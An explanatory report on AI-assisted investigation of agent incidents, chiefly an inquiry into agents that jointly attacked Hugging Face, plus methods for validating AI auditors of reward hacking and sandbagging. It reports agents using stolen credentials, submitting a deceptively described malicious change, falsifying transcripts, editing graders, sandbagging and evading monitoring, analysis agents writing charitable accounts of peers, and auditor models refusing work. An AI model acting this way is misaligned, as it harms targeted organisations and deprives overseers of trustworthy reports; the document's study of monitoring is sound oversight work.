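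To find out how much of the activity their transcripts covered, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 sampled messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. A more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts everyone had been studying until then covered about 30% of the activity.

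The same test went much better on the final set, where an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable writer of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it because some end early or have gaps.

The sample alone doesn't quite support the first of these conclusions, since 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as about 94.6%. The test also can't detect conversations elsewhere, because every sampled message came from the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the same system. Agents also shared files through outside services, but the investigators' scans suggested this was a small part of the total.

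This is a good check even though an AI did the searching, because each match points to a specific action in a transcript, which a person can open and compare with the message. A careless search would usually miss matches and so understate the coverage.

Times were another problem. The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for single actions, so nobody could say who had done what first. However, agents often saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that displayed the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the actions between them evenly:

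```
time = t1 + (t2 − t1) × (n − n1) / (n2 − n1)
```

Here n is the number of the step in the transcript, and n1 and n2 are the nearest steps with known times t1 and t2. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120. Step 105 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. If step 103 was a program that ran for eight minutes, the real time of step 105 would be after 14:08.

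The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, while the worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours.

OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes. This was the stronger test because the answers came from outside the transcripts, but with only ten estimates checked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. The times are accurate enough to show that the board turned to attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, but too rough to show which of two agents had an idea first if they were only a minute apart.

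The investigators also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Analysis agents had usually chosen these passages, so this reading was better suited to catching false claims than omissions. The investigators read some random passages too, but only a tiny fraction of the whole.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were simple. An agent that made an early draft of a figure left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims turned out to be unfounded when checked.

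Ordinary software can catch errors like the missing data, for example by comparing the number of records in a figure with the number in the dataset. It can also easily recompute differences between two datasets. Classification errors are harder to catch this way. A sweep for falsified entries found them in 96 transcripts but missed some entries the investigators knew about, by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier, broader sweep for deception had missed the falsification entirely. The final sweep classed at least 20% of agents as clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier versions with looser criteria put the figure at about 50%.

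The most worrying failure was one of judgement, as GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the other participating agents on the message board.

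Neither analysis agent lied outright, and someone who read only their write-ups would have found little to object to. They may have drifted toward the investigated agent's view because its transcript is full of its own justifications and contains almost no one else's. A human investigator who read only a suspect's diary might do the same. If so, it could help to give a separate judge the agent's actions without its reasoning and compare the two verdicts.

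Better prompts improved the results somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They expect that other errors remain in the analysis, and they warn that the anecdotes they selected may make the agents look too well-meaning or too impressive.

### A suspect among the analysts

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues write that they were "not robust to the possibility" that it deceived them. They noticed no specific lies but aren't confident that they would have. They worry because instances of the model had just cooperated with other agents in activity those instances knew was out of bounds, and reading about this at length might make an analysis agent more inclined to cover for them.

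There is no evidence that this happened, and carelessness explains the known errors well enough. For instance, the invented differences between datasets didn't protect anyone. But a model covering for its peers would also write overly charitable summaries, so the investigators can't rule out a motive from the content of the errors. Using a model from another company would have removed the most direct conflict of interest, but that model might still have shared some of GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses, and OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its raw transcripts.

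Some checks were more exposed to this risk than others. A dishonest analyst would have had difficulty faking the 20 timestamps that OpenAI looked up or the matches between messages and actions, but it could much more easily have left an incriminating passage out of a list of interesting ones. The findings about how many agents took part and when are therefore more reliable than those about what the agents rarely or never did, such as trying to deceive humans.

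### Infeasible without AI, unreliable with it

Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. A rough calculation supports this. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), an opinion piece in Semafor, compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At eight hours per novel, reading them would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years. Three people working twelve-hour days for six days have 216 hours. The comparison may underestimate the amount of text, as it implies only about a million tokens per transcript.

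Albergotti is nevertheless pessimistic about a common reply to warnings about rogue AI, which is that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side. Albergotti thinks this idea had a real test and "came up short". The main example is the approval from the message board, which Albergotti likens to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job. Albergotti also quotes Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation".

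The example is fair, but the inquiry was a narrow test of the idea. Investigators read records afterwards, with tools they largely built on the spot, so the inquiry provides little evidence about whether AI can stop an attack in progress. The evidence supports Albergotti's call for much more investment in such tools more directly than it supports the headline. The two judgements are also compatible, since a method can be both indispensable and unreliable.

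People's other option was to read a few dozen random transcripts carefully. That might have shown how agents typically justified joining the attack, but it couldn't have produced the timeline or traced how ideas spread through hundreds of runs.

The errors fit an earlier finding from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, published in May 2026, of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues cite its conclusion that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and that on hard tasks they often broke constraints and acted deceptively. The study covered models from before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, so the inquiry suggests that a newer model still had the weakness. But the inquiry had no human team doing the same work for comparison, and both judgements come from the same organisation. OpenAI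 has since released stronger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

Such mistakes can spread quickly. Five weeks after the inquiry was published, METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident before a US Senate subcommittee. He told the senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

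### Linking every label to its source

The investigators had to improvise. They no longer recall all the searches from the first visit, and they had no chance to inspect exactly what context one of their classifiers received for each message. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that came out two months later and addresses this kind of problem. It is free software from the UK's AI Security Institute for reading the transcripts of long agent runs.

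An evaluator first defines the categories to look for, such as "debugging" or "writing up". Ordinary code then extracts facts already in the log, including each turn's token count, messages from human operators and sub-agent launches. Judge models assign the categories. Everything goes onto one timeline, and a reviewer can trace any label or event back to the turns it came from. The software also stores the prompts, inputs and judges' answers, so others can re-examine a label later without rerunning the models.

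Pilditch and colleagues tried this method on a run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, produced 580 outputs and launched 79 sub-agents, and the whole run totalled about 13 million tokens. Opus 4.7 was also the judge, and it labelled the research activity in every output five times. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (81.7%). The timeline shows where the labels disagreed, so a reviewer knows which ones to treat with caution.

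Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely come up with ideas, or it may have done so in outputs labelled as something else, since each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was missing. The labels are still easier to check than a summary such as "the agent rarely had ideas", because a reader can open the two outputs, read the definition and look for counterexamples.

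The five labels can agree and still be wrong, just as an activation oracle can repeat a wrong answer. Measuring how often the labels are right would require people to label a sample independently, which Pilditch and colleagues haven't yet done.

In another test, software traced which files the agents had written and read, and either fixed rules or a judge was used to try to explain why. Of 922 cases in which one agent opened a file that another had written, 558 remained "unclear". Marking them as unclear avoids filling the gaps with a plausible story and helps the evaluator see what to fix. Part of the remedy here is to capture file commands and direct messages that the tracing had missed.

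The most convincing result needed no judge. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's paper, and in an unpublished paper by human researchers on the same problem, in three public registries:

| | Agent's paper | Human paper |
|---|---|---|
| References | 46 | 69 |
| Found in a registry | 20 | 60 |
| Matching title only | 8 | 5 |
| Not confirmed | 18 | 4 |

An unconfirmed reference may still be real, but somebody would have to check 39% of the agent's references by hand, compared with 6% of the humans'.

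GPT-5.6 Sol's sweeps at OpenAI already pointed to individual entries, so source links alone would not have solved the problem. Agents then turned those entries into summaries, and the investigators couldn't read far enough into the transcripts to verify many of the resulting accounts. A timeline covering every turn would have made missing data easier to notice. A direct link from each claim would have made the charitable account of the stolen credentials quicker to correct, but only if a reviewer opened the link. The judge might also have labelled the malicious change as harmless testing five times out of five.

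It is also unclear how well the tool would work at the scale of the inquiry, which covered about 1,300 runs. The published demonstration covers one run, and Pilditch and colleagues didn't compare reviewers with and without the tool.

### The access METR asked for

Better software is of little use to investigators who can't see the records. In October 2026 METR set out what it wants from developers in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal for regular assessments with published results. It asks developers to work with METR to produce and share evidence on three subjects:

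- **Alignment.** Assessors would analyse the developer's internal incidents, and whether training might be suppressing the evidence of worse problems.
- **Control.** They would examine whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught.
- **Acceleration.** They would estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own development of more capable AI.

The item on alignment is much broader than the Hugging Face inquiry, which covered a single attack and excluded the question of whether it was part of a pattern. During training, a company may penalise every kind of misbehaviour it notices. The model's transcripts would then look cleaner, either because the model had improved or because it now misbehaved in ways that nobody noticed. An assessor with only the final model's transcripts couldn't tell which, and would probably need records from before and during training.

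Most of this evidence exists only inside the companies. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. METR also needs assurance that a company can't quietly remove findings from the published report, because otherwise the company still controls what the public learns. METR's terms have varied considerably, as two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, while METR (2026) worked under the newer ones in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

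| Assessment | What the assessors saw | What the company could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, published May | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Withdraw silently during the pilot, or redact its own non-public information |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Transcripts, the message board, and conversations with nine researchers | Redact non-public information |
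| Anthropic misalignment review, October | Only the internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| Anthropic review on automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

The right to disclose redactions helps readers modestly. They still can't see what a company removed, but they can tell whether the conclusions depend on it. In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The terms therefore allowed public disagreement. Anthropic had the power to suppress the October review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

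Formal terms don't remove all pressure on investigators. METR acknowledges that in the pilot study it withheld some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Both teams stand by their conclusions, but the arrangement would be less vulnerable to this pressure if companies couldn't choose whether to have an inquiry.

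In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" these risks, because companies rarely make claims about losing control of their models that are precise enough to check, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. If that is right, the most valuable product of an investigation may be the evidence itself, published in enough detail for others to dispute the conclusions. Raw transcripts are hard to publish in that much detail. OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty passages of its agents' reasoning verbatim, although their private report contained more than a hundred.

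### What developers should keep

Many of the inquiry's difficulties came from records that OpenAI hadn't kept or couldn't supply in time. Each difficulty suggests something a developer could prepare before an incident.

| Difficulty in the inquiry | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| Transcripts had no times for single actions | A time for every action, from a clock outside the agent's control |
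| Some transcripts ended early, and restarts of the agents' containers erased parts of others | A copy of each action, sent to separate storage as it happens |
| The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it | Read-only copies of shared systems from the moment someone discovers an incident |
| The first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity | An index of every run, so that investigators can choose their own sample |
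| The investigators couldn't question the main model involved | A secure copy of the model that they can test under supervision |

Pilditch and colleagues would add records of what agents read, each version of the files they share, what sub-agents report back, and any tool failures. They also recommend that analysts keep a record of their own work, including which runs they chose, the definitions they used, the judges' settings and answers, the code, and the software and model versions. Without this record, a later investigator could check what the agents did but not how the first investigators reached their conclusions.

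Keeping the model is the most difficult request. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, a sensible response to its part in a large attack. But a transcript records only what an agent did in one situation. Investigators would have to run the model again to find out whether it would have attacked Hugging Face if its task had been solvable, or if another agent hadn't asked it to help.

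## Measuring how often an AI auditor is wrong

Anyone relying on a judge model's count, such as the 700 attackers in the Hugging Face inquiry, needs to know how many real cases the judge misses and how many harmless ones it flags. It is best to measure this in advance by running the judge on transcripts that people have already labelled.

### How to validate an auditor

Suppose a company wants an AI auditor to find runs in which its coding agents cheated. A sound validation would go roughly like this:

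1. People write down what counts as cheating, with examples of borderline cases.
2. They draw transcripts from the same kind of work that the auditor will later examine, and label them without seeing the auditor's verdicts. Two people label some of the same transcripts, which shows how often people disagree.
3. They divide the labelled transcripts into a tuning set and a test set. All runs of one task go into the same set, because otherwise the company could end up testing the auditor on near-copies of the cases it used for tuning.
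4. Using only the tuning set, they choose the model, write the prompt and decide which parts of a transcript the auditor sees. They also choose a threshold, which is the score at which a transcript counts as flagged.
5. They freeze all these choices, run the auditor on the test set, and calculate its detection rate and false-positive rate.

A lower threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The right threshold also differs between models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) gave six models the same prompt and set the threshold at an estimated 50% probability of cheating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless cases, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

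Researchers often compare auditors with a measure called AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

An auditor can also flag the right transcript for the wrong reason. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a test that guards against this by numbering every command in a transcript and requiring the auditor to list the ones that make up the cheating. Software then compares the list with labels the researchers have checked.

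### METR's labelled transcripts

METR had begun using AI monitors in its own model evaluations but had no labelled data to test them on, so it made some. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents running on 21 models and working on 403 software and research tasks.

The dataset focuses on two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means exploiting a task or its scoring to get a good score without doing what the task was meant to require. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

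| Type of transcript | Number | Did people review them? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking that nobody had asked for | 103 | Yes |
| Agents giving up although they had ample resources left | 32 | Yes |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as remarking that the task is a test | 49 | Yes |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour, produced on instruction | 1,505 | Yes |
| Harmless | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No |

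Some transcripts have more than one label, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total. METR found the unprompted reward hacking by looking for suspicious scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having models classify transcripts. People then reviewed every case. The dataset leaves out any unprompted reward hacking that all three methods missed.

METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the unreviewed group are wrong, or about 490 transcripts. An auditor that correctly flagged only those transcripts in the group would appear to have a 6% false-positive rate. METR avoided this problem by testing its monitors only on reviewed transcripts.

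The monitors were ordinary language models with a prompt. Software cut each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk to show the monitor what the task was. The monitor then gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR used the same prompt for every model and made little effort to improve it.

The highest AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 79% to 92%, because there were only about 100 cases of reward hacking. The test was also fairly easy, because the monitors only had to distinguish one kind of misbehaviour from entirely harmless runs.

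Some of the mistakes were surprisingly basic. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead altered the scorer's clock so that it ran a thousand times slower. A comment in the agent's code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

Most monitors also gave few scores between the extremes of 0 and 10. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 4 to 6 changes almost nothing, so a company may be unable to get the false-positive rate it wants.

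### The same test a year later

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

All the auditors recognised one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved programming-contest problems. o3 noticed that its code shared a library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. The auditors missed some trickier cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking and describes the missed cases as subtle. It puts detection of sandbagging at 71–81%.

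GPT-5's detection rate was 98% in Hall and Thompson's test but 87% in METR's, where it was also the best monitor. The reason for the gap is unclear. Hall and Thompson kept their prompt close to METR's, so a better prompt probably doesn't explain it. The two teams may have tested different transcripts, since METR publicly released only 7,179 of its own. The same model's detection rate can apparently differ by about 11 percentage points between two tests built on one dataset.

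The best result on sandbagging rose only from 78% in METR's test to about 80% in the rerun, despite a year of progress in AI. This may be because some of these transcripts don't contain enough evidence for any auditor to judge them correctly.

Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, which covers risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild". They conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that using them to catch nearly every case isn't feasible because they would raise too many false alarms.

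### Sandbagging on instruction

METR searched its existing transcripts for sandbagging and found none of the severe kinds, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have revealed that the sandbagging was staged, so METR had another Claude model rewrite the reasoning. In one example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

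An auditor that can read the reasoning in such a run can see the agent admit to the sabotage. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but remained about as good at detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. The 80% therefore mainly measures how well auditors recognise sabotage that an agent plans in writing.

Results were much worse when the sandbaggers had been trained rather than instructed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging, even with access to the models' internal activity. Methods based only on behaviour failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model convincingly.

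Only further training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full ability. But this also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so treating any improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms. METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging.

### Why most flags can be false

These test results don't show what share of flags would be correct in real use, because that share, called precision, depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, 2% of which contain misbehaviour, and the auditor flags 80% of the runs with misbehaviour and 5% of those without it.

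| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25%. At ten minutes per flag, the company's staff would spend over 1,000 hours reading flagged runs, three quarters of it on harmless ones, and would still miss 400 cases.

A base rate of 2% is realistic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research group Transluce used AI judges to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. In about 2%, they seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work.

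According to OpenTools, Hall and Thompson count 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate and a 98% detection rate would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of runs were bad.

An auditor's precision falls as the agents it checks misbehave less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If only 0.2% of the company's runs contained misbehaviour, the same auditor would catch 160 cases and raise 4,990 false alarms, so its precision would be 3%.

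The company could choose a stricter threshold. If this reduced the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate stayed at 80%, precision in the original example would rise to 62%, but a stricter threshold normally lowers the detection rate too. The company could also accept the false alarms and use the auditor only as a first filter. METR did this in its earlier work on reward hacking, where both of its detection methods had very high false-positive rates and people reviewed the remaining cases.

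### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

The same auditor can still help to estimate prevalence, the share of all runs that contain misbehaviour. The company doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, only roughly how many. Flags come from two sources, bad runs that the auditor detects and harmless runs that it flags by mistake:

```
flag rate = prevalence × detection rate
          + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate
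```

Solving this for prevalence gives:

```
prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate)
           / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

           = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02
```

The auditor flagged 6.5% of runs, and the correction recovers the true figure of 2%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists have long used it to adjust results from imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in full.

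The result depends heavily on how precisely the company knows the false-positive rate. If it measured a rate of 5% on 1,014 harmless transcripts, the same number that people reviewed for MALT, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.8% to 6.5%. With those two values, the formula gives a prevalence of 3.5% or zero, so the company couldn't tell whether its agents misbehaved at all. To know the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point, it would need about 7,300 labelled harmless runs, and the prevalence estimate would still range from 1.3% to 2.7%.

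Common misbehaviour is much easier to measure. If 20% of runs were bad, the uncertainty from the 1,014 transcripts would make the estimate vary only from about 18% to 21%. Hall and Thompson's favourable conclusion about prevalence therefore holds for common misbehaviour, but it would hold for rare misbehaviour only with far more human labelling than their main dataset contains.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the fraction's denominator before trusting a corrected figure. Here the denominator is 0.75, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.3 points. For a poor auditor that detects 30% of bad runs and flags 25% of harmless ones, the denominator is only 0.05, and the same error changes the estimate by 20 points.

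### When the error rates shift

The correction assumes that the auditor makes mistakes at the same rates in real use as it did in the test. The next table shows how the estimate changes if those rates differ. In every row, the true prevalence is 2% and the company uses the original rates of 80% and 5% in the formula.

| What changes in real use | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 2.0% |
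| Detection rate falls to 52% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| False-positive rate rises to 7% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| False-positive rate falls to 3% | 4.5% | −0.6% |

A small change in the false-positive rate throws the estimate off more than a large drop in the detection rate does, because nearly all the runs are harmless. The company would know the negative estimate was wrong, since it is obviously impossible, but would have no such warning about the 4.6%.

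Shifts of this size do occur. Quan and colleagues combined several public datasets, including MALT and another collection of long transcripts in which agents use tools. With the same prompt and threshold, the four strongest models had detection rates 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on these two datasets than on the others. The datasets differ in many ways, so transcript length may not be the cause. But a company that validated its auditor on short examples and then used it on long agent runs could easily overestimate its detection rate.

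Training an auditor for the task doesn't necessarily help. Quan and colleagues trained a small model to detect misbehaviour in multiple-choice answers. Its AUROC was 0.999 on new multiple-choice cases but 0.492 on free-form transcripts, which is no better than guessing.

Error rates can also change over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening, so a detection rate measured on last year's transcripts may be too high for this year's models. Auditing could itself lower the detection rate if, as Gans and Holden predict, it leaves mainly the better-hidden violations.

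Comparisons between models are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler used one judge to grade two models' biology answers. The denominator of the fraction was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, so the judge's error rates measured on one model's answers would have been badly wrong for the other's. In one such comparison, the corrected figures ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. A company that used a single set of error rates to compare two agents' misbehaviour could make the same mistake.

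The best protection is to label some of the real runs. In the example with 100,000 runs, reviewers could read 500 random runs that the auditor flagged and 500 that it didn't. They would expect to find about 123 bad runs in the first group and 2 in the second:

```
6,500 × 123/500 + 93,500 × 2/500 = 1,599 + 374 = 1,973
```

This estimate is close to the true number, 2,000, and it doesn't depend on error rates from any earlier test. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group. If the reviewers happened to find 5 bad runs there instead of 2, the estimate would rise to about 2,530.

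Transluce's checks were weaker on this point. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that the researchers tried their definitions on 100 random runs, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the judge's labels with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then acted as a sceptical verifier of the severe cases. This step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover cases the judge missed. If the judge missed 20% of cases and the verifier made no mistakes, a measured rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 2.5%.

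Comparing two detection methods can also help estimate how many cases both missed. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a monitor found four reward-hacking runs in one set, and a search for unusually high scores found three, two of which the monitor also found. If the methods work independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Together they found five, so they probably missed about one. These numbers are tiny, and the estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases, as two related AI auditors might.

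### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge an AI auditor's findings only with some basic facts about how it worked.

| What to disclose | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, its settings, and any change of model during the audit |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the definition of the misbehaviour and the threshold |
| Input | Which parts of each transcript the auditor saw, including whether it saw the agent's reasoning |
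| Sample | How the company chose the runs, and how many it left out |
| Error rates | Detection and false-positive rates with their uncertainty, and the cases used to measure them |
| Human checks | How many flagged and unflagged runs people read, and how often they disagreed with the auditor |
| Refusals | How many runs the auditor refused or failed to assess, and what happened to them |

The model version matters because abilities change quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in policy research. The best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The paper's precision figures come from an older model than the one that reached 99%, so the two results do not describe the same system.

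An agent's reasoning can help an auditor or mislead it. It helped METR's monitors detect sandbagging. But *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic review in which Claude's reasoning persuaded a monitor that a real environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

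Refusals are easy to overlook. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. In *How good are slop vestigators*, a test of how well agents investigate a message board, Fable 5.1 refused every request. Opus 5's refusals were less visible because it switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through two of its three half-hour runs and all three of its two-hour runs. A report that named only Opus 5 would have credited it with work partly done by Opus 4.8.

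An auditor may also refuse only some transcripts, quite possibly the most alarming ones. Suppose it refuses 3,000 of the company's 100,000 runs, including 1,000 of the 2,000 that contain misbehaviour. If it detects 80% of the remaining bad runs, it catches 800, or 40% of all the bad runs. Leaving out the refused runs would give a reported detection rate of 80%.

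## Auditors that share the weaknesses of what they audit

A company could have a second AI auditor check the runs that its first auditor refused or cleared. This helps only if the second auditor fails on different runs. Related models may share blind spots with each other and with the model they are checking.

### When two auditors miss the same cases

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations get past both. If their mistakes are correlated, more do:

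```
missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)
               = 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12
```

Here m is the share each auditor misses, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each auditor misses 20%, adding a second auditor reduces the missed share to 4% when r is 0, but only to 12% when r is 0.5.

Correlated errors also make auditors look better than they are. An investigator can estimate how many cases the two auditors missed by comparing what each found, as with METR's two detection methods, but only if their mistakes are independent. The table shows an example with 100 violations.

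| Correlation | Found by at least one auditor | Really missed by both | Estimated as missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

As auditors share more weaknesses with the systems they audit, they miss more violations but seem to miss fewer. To measure this overlap, the investigator needs cases where the right answer is already known.

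Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has to adjust for chance because accurate models agree often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. For multiple-choice questions with n options, the formula is:

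```
CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)
     / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1)
```

Here, a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Observed agreement is how often the models would pick the same option if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Two different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, does not distinguish between wrong answers. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would.

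An auditor that only reports whether a run contains a violation has two possible answers. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the auditors agree on 84% of the violations, because both catch 72% and both miss 12%. Since each catches 80%, their expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. CAPA is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, the same as the correlation.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

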